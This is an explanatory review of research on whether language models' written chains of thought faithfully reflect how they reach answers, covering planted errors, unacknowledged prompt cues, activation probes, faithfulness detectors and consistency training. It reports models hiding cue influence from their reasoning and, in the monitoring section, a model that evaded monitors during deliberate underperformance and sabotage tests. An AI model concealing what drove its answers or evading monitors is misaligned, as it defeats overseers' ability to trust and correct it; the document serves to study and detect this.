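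In one case, the planted sum led the reasoning to a result of $20, but the final answer was the correct $18. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, 55% to 78% of the R1 models' responses combined wrong reasoning with a right answer. The R1 models corrected the error within the reasoning in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and reached the right answer without correcting it in 20.1%. On a harder set of problems, it corrected the reasoning in 81.9% of cases.

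Silent recovery also occurred on new problems that had never been public, so answers remembered from training can't fully explain it. To test whether the models were ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again from the question, Phan and colleagues hid the question, and silent recovery continued. They conclude that the models detect the error internally. But a chain that contains "3 + 4 = 6" still contains 3 + 4, so a model can redo the sum without noticing the error.

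There is also some evidence for a detector. The researchers calculated the average difference between the activations in silent recoveries and in ordinary correct answers. Adding this difference to the activations made the models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. Sun and colleagues' probe results are compatible with this, since they suggest a network can hold part of the right sum while writing a wrong one.

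Not all models recover from errors silently. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to write out solutions to tasks such as multiplication and small sudokus never corrected an error without first writing that they had recognised one. The researchers looked only for certain kinds of error and had trained the models on a fixed format, which may explain why these models differed from those that recover silently.

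### Following a slip through a solution

Someone reading a finished solution can't edit a step to see whether the answer changes, but a mistake the model made itself can serve the same purpose. If later figures follow from the wrong number, the model used the text it had written. If the answer is right even though the wrong number should have led to a different one, something the model didn't write down contributed to it.

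The GPT response that wrote 32/243 instead of 32/729 gave odds of 5.62 to 1 for cage A. Those are exactly the odds the wrong fraction implies, so they almost certainly came from the written text. The choice of cage A isn't evidence either way, because the correct fraction leads to the same choice. In general, many slips leave the choice of cage unchanged, so a right choice after a wrong likelihood is poor evidence of unwritten computation. Checking whether the posterior follows from the written likelihood is a better test.

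In a longer example from *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a model gave the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1. It made three more such errors and used the wrong remainders in later products, and its final answer agreed with them. In another case from the same paper, a model correctly showed that each of two pairs of statements determined a number, but wrongly accepted a third pair as well. It then chose an option that contradicted its valid results, as the GPT response did when it calculated 0.622 for cage A but named cage B.

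The triangle example from Barez and colleagues gives the opposite result, since the model wrote 16 but went on to use the correct 13.

Phan and colleagues also measured how often reasoning models recover from their own errors, rather than planted ones. At most 1.9% of responses had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. The paper calls this the recovery rate, but most responses had no error to recover from, so it is fairer to count only those whose reasoning was wrong. For R1-8B on GSM8K, 15.6% of responses had wrong reasoning and a wrong answer, and 1.9% had wrong reasoning and a right answer, so the model recovered in about 11% of the responses with wrong reasoning. This was the highest rate for any of the models. With planted errors, the R1 models recovered at least 55% of the time.

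The gap probably arises because the two kinds of error occur on different problems. Researchers plant an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 in problems that the model can usually solve. A model's own errors occur where it had difficulty, so it is less likely to have the right value from another source. Planted errors therefore make it look as if models silently correct their own errors more often than they do.

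The low natural rate mostly helps anyone diagnosing errors from a transcript, because it means wrong reasoning and wrong answers usually go together. But this alone doesn't show that the answer depends on the written reasoning, since misunderstanding the question can produce both a wrong derivation and a wrong answer. A specific wrong number that reappears in later products, like 32/243, is much harder to explain this way.

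### When the answer needs the text

Another argument that models rely on their written steps does not require interventions. A transformer can do only a limited number of successive operations in one pass. If it solves a task that needs more, some of its text must have carried intermediate results from one pass to the next.

The argument is strongest for tasks like the longest sums in Lanham and colleagues' study or a posterior that requires 48 densities. It is weaker when the model only has to name a cage, because a rough estimate of the odds is enough. Newer models can also solve longer problems without writing out steps, so they may not need a derivation that an older model needed. This would explain why the larger models in the 2023 experiments relied less on their text.

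Even where a model needs the written text to reach its answer, the argument doesn't show that it needs every line, or that the text includes everything that influenced the answer. The argument also doesn't show how the network got from one written number to the next, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 illustrates.

Li and colleagues distinguish between chain of thought as computation, where the written steps help produce the answer, and chain of thought as rationalisation, where the steps justify an answer the model reached by other means. They argue that the steps are more likely to help produce the answer when the task is difficult, drawing on Lanham's experiments and a 2025 paper by Scott Emmons and colleagues.

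They looked for the difference inside Qwen 3-4B as it judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful. They used matched safe and unsafe requests to find a direction in the model's activations that represents safety. They then inserted flawed reasoning halfway through each chain and tracked the activations along this direction. The insertion changed the activations for many steps afterwards in "hard" cases, but had a small effect that soon faded in "easy" ones.

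This fits the distinction, but the comparison is partly circular. Li and colleagues classed a case as hard when flawed reasoning changed the model's output, so the activations had to change somewhere. The new finding is that the change persisted through later steps rather than appearing only at the end. The study also concerns a safety judgement, so its results might not apply to calculations.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose a third way to regard the text. They distinguish the reasoning tokens, which the network takes as input, from the reasoning text, which is what those tokens mean to an English reader. Each pass through the network starts afresh, and the tokens carry the state from one pass to the next. On this view, the tokens can be essential to the answer even though the text doesn't explain it. To understand the process, a reader should study how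 later passes use each token rather than what the sentences mean.

The warning applies more to phrases such as "therefore" or "let me check" than to numbers. Such phrases may play a quite different role in the network's computation than a reader would expect. But when 32/243 leads to odds of 5.62 to 1, the network has used the fraction with its ordinary mathematical meaning. The paraphrasing results from 2023 also suggest that the written steps carry their ordinary meaning, since a private code would have been unlikely to survive rewording. However, those results come from a single model with short chains, and long chains from current reasoning models could be different.

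### Mistakes and answers that come before the text

Researchers with access to a model's activations can check whether something is already determined before the model writes it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew all its training data. Each problem defines many quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and asks for one of them. The researchers kept the arithmetic easy by using only the numbers 0 to 22 and returning to 0 after 22, so 17 + 13 = 7.

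The model almost always calculated only the quantities it needed, although nobody had given it a written plan. Probes showed that it had worked out which quantities were necessary by the end of the question, before it wrote the first step. On problems like those in its training, the probes identified the necessary quantities with more than 99% accuracy.

In otherwise correct solutions to the longest problems in the harder set, the model calculated 1,566 quantities that it didn't need. In 76% of these cases, the mistake was detectable before the model wrote anything, because the probe had already marked the quantity as necessary.

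For wrong solutions, Ye and colleagues applied the probes to the activations just before each sentence. The first wrong step was often an attempt to calculate a quantity whose inputs hadn't been calculated yet. In 53% of the wrong solutions to the same longest problems, the probes showed that the model treated the quantity as both needed and ready to calculate. Ye and colleagues write that the errors mainly stem from such misjudgements, which is a little strong given that the probes found them in only about half of the wrong solutions.

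These are planning errors, and the study deliberately avoided arithmetic slips. It suggests that some errors in a solution come from computation that the written steps don't show. If GPT-3.5 ignored the die in a cage problem, it may have done so before it wrote the first line, while a wrong product may arise only when the model reaches the multiplication. No one has tested this on the GPT models.

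The final answer can also be settled early in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on multiple-choice questions. They tried to predict each model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning, using a probe on the model's activations, a prompt that forced the model to answer immediately, and a second language model, the monitor, which read the text and reported whether it had reached an answer.

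On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor became accurate only later. The models kept writing as if they were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compared the tasks by measuring the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the activations did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's text still lagged behind its activations on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions.

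When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence was high, they cut token use by 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. But some of the text did reflect the model's computation. Backtracking and stated realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift, though the evidence was mixed on whether they happened at the same step as the shift.

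A model that settles on its answer early for recall questions won't necessarily do so for calculations. And if it settles on an answer partway through its reasoning, the text before that point may have produced the answer. In ProteinWorld, the models calculated the posterior in writing, then checked it for thousands of tokens. Cutting the checks would save many tokens, but the answer would still have relied on the written calculation.

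### Which steps make a difference

A chain of thought can have hundreds of steps, and an answer may depend on only a few of them. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step and tested whether a reader could recognise the important ones.

They stopped a chain before a given step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included. If s is the text so far and a is the step, its importance is

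$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer without having committed to the step, and Q(s,a) is the chance once the step is in place. In a geometry problem, a step in which the model wondered whether it had set up the problem wrongly had no effect. A very similar step, in which it questioned the coordinates of one point, revealed a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

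Du and colleagues applied this to mathematics problems solved by small Qwen3 models, mostly without extended reasoning. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 0.1. In the smallest model's solutions, about 1.8% of steps qualified.

The other 98% of steps may still have been useful, because the measure finds steps where the outcome was uncertain, which is different from finding steps the model relied on. Suppose a model solves the cage problem correctly every time, always by writing out 8/729 and 1/64. The chance of a right answer is 100% before and after every step, so no step counts as consequential, yet the model may be unable to find the posterior without those fractions. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical expression.

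The paper also found that with extended reasoning turned on, 61% of the smallest model's responses were likely to succeed from the first step on, up from 24%. Each of the 50 trials let the model write a complete solution, so this result doesn't show that the model had the answer before writing. The paper nevertheless describes these problems as effectively solved before the response begins.

A slip should show up clearly on this measure because it can sharply lower the chance of a right answer. In wrong responses, the step that stated the final answer was the most likely to be consequential. The researchers take this to mean that the models without extended reasoning often produced a wrong answer at the very end instead of building up to it. GPT-4o's contradictory choices of cage would fit this interpretation.

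Language models that read the solutions were poor at picking out the consequential steps. The researchers scored how well each model ranked those steps above the rest. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.6. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of that maximum. With training, models reached about half of it on responses with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on responses with right answers.

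So the text helps a reader find the error in a wrong solution, though far from reliably. Some of that success may take little skill, since a judge can do fairly well on wrong responses just by pointing to the last line.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from activations

If the text alone is insufficient, a detector might do better by reading the activations as the model writes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called VERITAS. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in an intermediate activation would affect what the model writes later. The lens expresses each activation as a set of words that the activation makes more likely.

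The researchers took pairs of reasoning chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and found the words that best separated them at each layer and stage. In faithful chains, the activations stayed closer to words about the problem's context, and words about checking became more common later. In unfaithful chains, the activations moved early towards words about explaining and reporting. A simple classifier then labelled new chains using the strength of these words and how it changed across layers and stages.

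Wang and colleagues tested the VERITAS detector on five datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and on unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 0.5. VERITAS averaged 0.749 on chains from a Qwen3 model and 0.737 on chains from Llama 3.1. On the Qwen3 chains, a language model that read only the text averaged about 0.58, and a test that cut the chain short averaged about 0.61. On AQuA, the algebra problems from the 2023 experiments, VERITAS scored 0.765, the text-reading model 0.673 and the cutting test 0.578.

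The detector learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, including any systematic mistakes in them. The words that separate the two groups are only correlated with faithfulness. To show that the difference causes unfaithful reasoning, researchers would need to change the activations.

A balanced accuracy of 0.75 is also too low for screening when unfaithful chains are rare. If 100 out of 1,000 chains were unfaithful and the detector correctly classified 75% of each group, it would flag 75 unfaithful chains and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four warnings would be false.

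## What the written steps leave out

A written solution is incomplete if the answer also depended on something the solution never mentions, such as a statement in the prompt that a professor guessed cage A. Researchers look for such omissions by editing the prompt, because the missing factor is there and editing the written steps can't reveal it.

### Planting a cue

In the standard experiment, the model answers each question twice, once without a cue and once with a cue that points to a particular answer. The researchers take the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer and count how many of the written explanations mention the cue.

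For example, suppose a model answers 200 probability problems with four options each. It then answers them again, but each problem now includes a remark that a professor favours an option the model didn't choose the first time. The model repeats its first answer on 130 problems, switches to the professor's option on 60, and switches to one of the other two options on 10. If its written steps mention the professor in 21 of those 60 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 21/60, or 35%.

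The 10 switches to other options show that some answers change by chance, since nothing in the prompt favoured those options. That is about 5 per option, so about 5 of the 60 switches to the professor's option were probably chance too. In those cases, a text that doesn't mention the professor omits nothing relevant. Excluding those cases, the rate is 21/55, or 38%. The professor may also have influenced some of the 130 unchanged answers, but the experiment can't detect that.

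Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned them.

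*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) explains why this result rules out the possibility that a question affects the answer only through the written text. If it did, prompts that led to equivalent texts would lead to the same answer. In Turpin's cases, the answers differed although no text mentioned the biasing feature, so the prompt must also affect the answer by another route. The argument is approximate because the texts were only roughly equivalent. A cue can also work through the text, for instance by making the model write a wrong fraction that leads to the cued answer. The answer then depends on the written steps, but they don't show why the model wrote the wrong fraction.

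Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Written reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training made a model exploit such cues more often, it acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

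Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 exam questions and six cues that all pointed to the same wrong answer. One cue only reordered the options and rarely worked. The other five produced 10,276 switches. Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 read each text and judged whether its answer depended on the cue. In the other, software searched for words that suggested a mention of the cue, such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the texts that contained none.

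| Cue in the prompt | Switches | Acknowledged, judged by Claude | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
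| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor has the highest acknowledgement rate by word search and the second-lowest by Claude's judgement. Many texts probably mention the professor's view and then present their own argument for the same answer. The word search counts such a text as an acknowledgement, but Claude may not if it judges that the argument doesn't depend on the professor. Strictly, a text only has to mention the professor to be complete, but one like this still gives a wrong impression of how much the professor's view influenced the answer.

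With Claude as the judge, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 39% in the 2025 experiment. But Young's cues were more explicit, the judging was broader, and the provider may have updated the model. An acknowledgement rate therefore applies only to the model, cues and judge used, and comparisons between studies are unreliable.

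These rates also don't show how often the cues changed a model's answer. By Claude's count, a model switched to the cued answer without acknowledging the cue in 3,115 of the 29,880 runs with one of the five cues, or about 10%.

### Omissions without a planted cue

Few real prompts tell a model which answer a grader expects. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for omissions on ordinary questions instead. It used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions whose answers must differ, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A.

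One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answers no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it writes that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answers no. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second. The hemisphere argument would have given the right answer both times, so something else must have affected which argument the model used.

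In the main experiment, each model answered every question ten times. The researchers flagged a pair if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. Suppose the right answers are no and yes, and the model answers no n₁ times to one question and n₂ times to the other. The difference in accuracy is then

$$\frac{n_1}{10} - \left(1 - \frac{n_2}{10}\right) = \frac{n_1+n_2}{10} - 1$$

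This reaches 0.5 when at least 15 of the 20 answers are no. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of the same type, and its errors on the pair had to go in that direction.

The researchers flagged 13.49% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% ambiguity remains, which could account for all 18 of DeepSeek-R1's flagged pairs but can't account for GPT-4o-mini's rate.

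A change of wording might also lead a model to recall different facts. If a model recalls a wrong release date and uses it, the text may fully show how the model went wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the texts within each flagged pair to see how much this explains. In the median model, 52% of flagged pairs differed only in the facts, so recall could explain them. Another 18% used the same facts but a different argument, which recall can't explain. Probes also detected part of the lean towards yes or no in the activations before the reasoning began.

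The same test would work on cage problems. If an experimenter swaps only the names of the two cages, the answer should swap too. A model that still answers "cage A" is responding to the name, and its written calculation is unlikely to mention that. Passing the test wouldn't show that the written steps are complete, because a model can answer consistently and still leave out a factor that affects both versions equally.

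Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unjustified steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. A language model picked out the steps each solution depended on and flagged those that were clearly illogical and not acknowledged as such. The researchers then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

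One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, finds a solution for n = 1 and tries one combination for n = 2, which fails. Its response then cites "careful examination of the constraints" to rule out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the response contains no such examination, which makes the claim similar to Gemini's invented simulation. The response also states the solution for n = 1 as a = 3, b = 3, c = 2, but calculates with b = 2 and c = 3.

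The model may have recalled the answer or guessed it from the two cases it tried. If it guessed, the text shows its real evidence and only overstates its strength. Such shortcuts were about 17 percentage points less common in reasoning models' correct solutions than in conventional models'. They also recurred on particular problems. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with 18.8% of solutions overall.

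### Judging one text at a time

Someone who reads a single solution can't compare it with one the model wrote for a different prompt. *FaithCoT-Bench* tests whether automatic methods can identify individual unfaithful solutions. Two experts labelled solutions by two small open models and two commercial models to questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general facts.

| | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
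|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged 23% of the texts with right answers unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. So they accepted nearly half of the texts with wrong answers as true accounts of how the model went wrong. Mu and colleagues assumed that written solutions were true accounts in this sense when they used them to diagnose GPT-4's errors.

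The benchmark scores each detection method by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful texts that the method flags. A perfect score is 100. These are the results for some of the methods on AQuA, the algebra questions that Lanham and colleagues also used:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
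| Random guessing | 37.4 | 40.7 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| Cutting the text short | 53.3 | 28.6 | 10.7 | 30.3 |
| Adding a mistake | 66.7 | 59.2 | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| A language model judges each step | 70.3 | 72.3 | 46.3 | 37.5 |
| A language model judges the whole text | 67.8 | 73.3 | 54.5 | 41.6 |

Language models that read the text usually did best but still made many errors. Adding a mistake worked better in algebra than on factual questions, probably because each step of an algebraic solution depends more closely on the one before.

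F1 falls when unfaithful texts are rarer, so the commercial models' lower scores don't establish the paper's suggestion that their unfaithful texts are more convincing and therefore harder to detect. A method that catches 80% of unfaithful texts and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones scores 76 if a quarter of the texts are unfaithful, but only 51 if 7% are. Random guessing scored much lower on the two commercial models, which suggests that fewer of their texts were unfaithful.

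A more basic problem with the labels is that the experts couldn't observe what happened inside the models, so they looked for signs in the text, most often skipped steps. They agreed closely, but they could all have missed an omission that left no sign. For example, they would probably have accepted Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 in 36 + 59. Conversely, a terse solution may skip steps only because the model didn't write out routine work. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method reproduces the experts' judgements, which may differ from what happened inside the network.

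### What an unmentioned cue shows

Experiments with planted cues identify a cause of the model's answer that the written steps omit, but researchers disagree about what this implies. The question matters because many researchers treat the written steps as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers using chain of thought treated it this way.

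*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that failing to mention a cue isn't enough to make a text unfaithful. According to the paper, calling the text unfaithful on that basis assumes that a network's internal computation can be translated cleanly into a step-by-step narrative. Any written account has to leave out some of what happened in the network. The objection is reasonable, but leaving out a cue that reversed the answer is more serious than most omissions, because a reader who wants to know why the model chose cage A needs to know about the professor.

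METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a different objection and tests it. A model can use a professor's stated answer without calculating anything, so it doesn't need to write about it. But if a cue takes several steps to work out, the model needs to do so in the text, where the steps should then appear. The same argument has been made about questions, where the answer must rely on the text if the task is too long for one pass.

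METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice letters, so a model that gave the right one had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles. One puzzle gave the answer, 4,056, as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin sentence, which has 54 characters including spaces.

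To find out which clues required written steps, METR measured how much probability Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B each gave to a clue's answer when they had to respond immediately. The probability was at least 99% for simple clues, such as the professor's opinion. METR classed a clue as needing written steps if the probability was 1% or less. Among 21,272 responses that used such a clue, METR found only three that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model worked it out.

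This criterion doesn't require the text to say truthfully where a calculation came from. In an example METR invented, the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this text as faithful in a relaxed sense because it shows the calculation, although it gives a false source. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models often failed, even on complex clues. The results therefore support the claim that hard steps appear in the text, but not the claim that the text is complete.

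METR also tested whether the text was informative enough to be useful. It gave another language model the problem and the response, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem or used a clue. This detector caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It caught nearly as many when the clue was simple and the text often didn't acknowledge it, probably partly because the text gave the answer to a very hard problem without showing how to solve it. METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and notes that this could have made them mention the clues more often.

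A fully stated probability problem allows a similar check, because a sound calculation can't lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the professor's guess changes a model's answer from cage B to cage A in the worked example, where the posterior for cage A is 0.231. A text that argues for cage A must then contain a wrong number, a wrong method or a choice that doesn't follow from its own posterior. A careful grader can find that error without knowing about the guess. If the text multiplies the fractions correctly, the product is right even if the text doesn't mention a cue that influenced the model's answer.

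However, the text may not show why the model made an error. One GPT response to the worked example said that 8/729 is larger than 1/64. If the prompt includes a professor's guess, the same false comparison could be an ordinary slip or an effect of the guess. Repeating the problem with and without the guess is more informative than rereading the solution. If the false comparison appears in 5% of responses without the guess and 40% with it, the guess causes about seven in eight of the errors in the second group.

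When a cue points to the right answer and the written derivation is plausible, a reader has little reason to suspect that the model used the cue. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful cues but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Monitoring and summaries in 2026

Developers read chains of thought partly to catch unwanted behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect such behaviour from the text. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being complete, since METR's detector succeeded with texts that left out the clue.

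OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, monitors sometimes missed deliberate underperformance and sabotage. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it for most lengths of output.

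OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That inference fits METR's results on clues that need written steps. But the risk will extend to more tasks if models continue to do more without writing, as Redwood Research's measurements suggest they will.

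Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design has changed to use looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets a network carry out more successive steps without writing them down. Several AI safety experts told the magazine they were mainly worried that other companies would follow and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

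OpenAI's tests concern concealed behaviour, so they don't show how often the written steps of an ordinary calculation leave something out. Outside researchers often can't measure that either, because some providers don't publish the full reasoning. Google's interface gave Filbry and colleagues only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and Arcuschin and colleagues excluded OpenAI's reasoning models because the models' full reasoning isn't public.

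A summary can leave out information from the original text. Suppose a model writes 32/243 instead of 32/729, and the summary mentions only that the model calculated both likelihoods. A reader may still notice that the posterior is wrong, but can't find the mistake. A summary can also omit the model's acknowledgement that a cue affected its answer.

Young's results give some idea of how much a reader can lose without the full reasoning. A search for telltale words found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the cue, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. Summaries might keep more of it, but Young didn't test them.

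### Training for consistency

Developers can make written reasoning more complete by training the model to mention a cue, or by training it not to let the cue affect the answer. In a cage problem, it is better for the professor's guess to have no effect, because the prompt already determines the posterior. Arcuschin and colleagues cite promising results for both methods. In one study, training models to mention cues reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. In another, training models to give the same answer with and without one kind of bias also helped with eight kinds not used in training.

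Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general form of such training. Most training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise two answers that are acceptable individually but contradict each other. They add a term for consistency across related prompts:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and ℒ measures how well the model does on separate examples. φ is 0 when a set of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't. E averages φ over many sets, and λ controls how much consistency counts.

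To apply this to a chain of thought, the trainer changes a factor that the text presented as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the text implies. Suppose a model names cage B in the worked example and writes that the die determined its answer. If the number of die faces that select cage A is raised from three to seven, the posterior for cage A rises from 0.231 to 0.621, so the model should now name cage A. If it still names cage B, φ is −1. If the text doesn't mention the professor, removing the professor's guess should leave the answer unchanged.

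Arcuschin and colleagues suggest a simpler version, which penalises a model for giving the same answer to a question and its reverse. A model could avoid this penalty by getting both questions wrong, so it can't replace training on right answers. Consistency doesn't correct arithmetic either, because a model that always left out the same factor of 1/3 and wrote down the resulting fraction could pass a consistency test with a wrong posterior every time.

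Pres and colleagues note that a model could also avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious, unhelpful answers, so they recommend combining consistency with the usual training. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made some models more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user). The researchers had built those models specifically to study such effects, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it would be in ordinary models.
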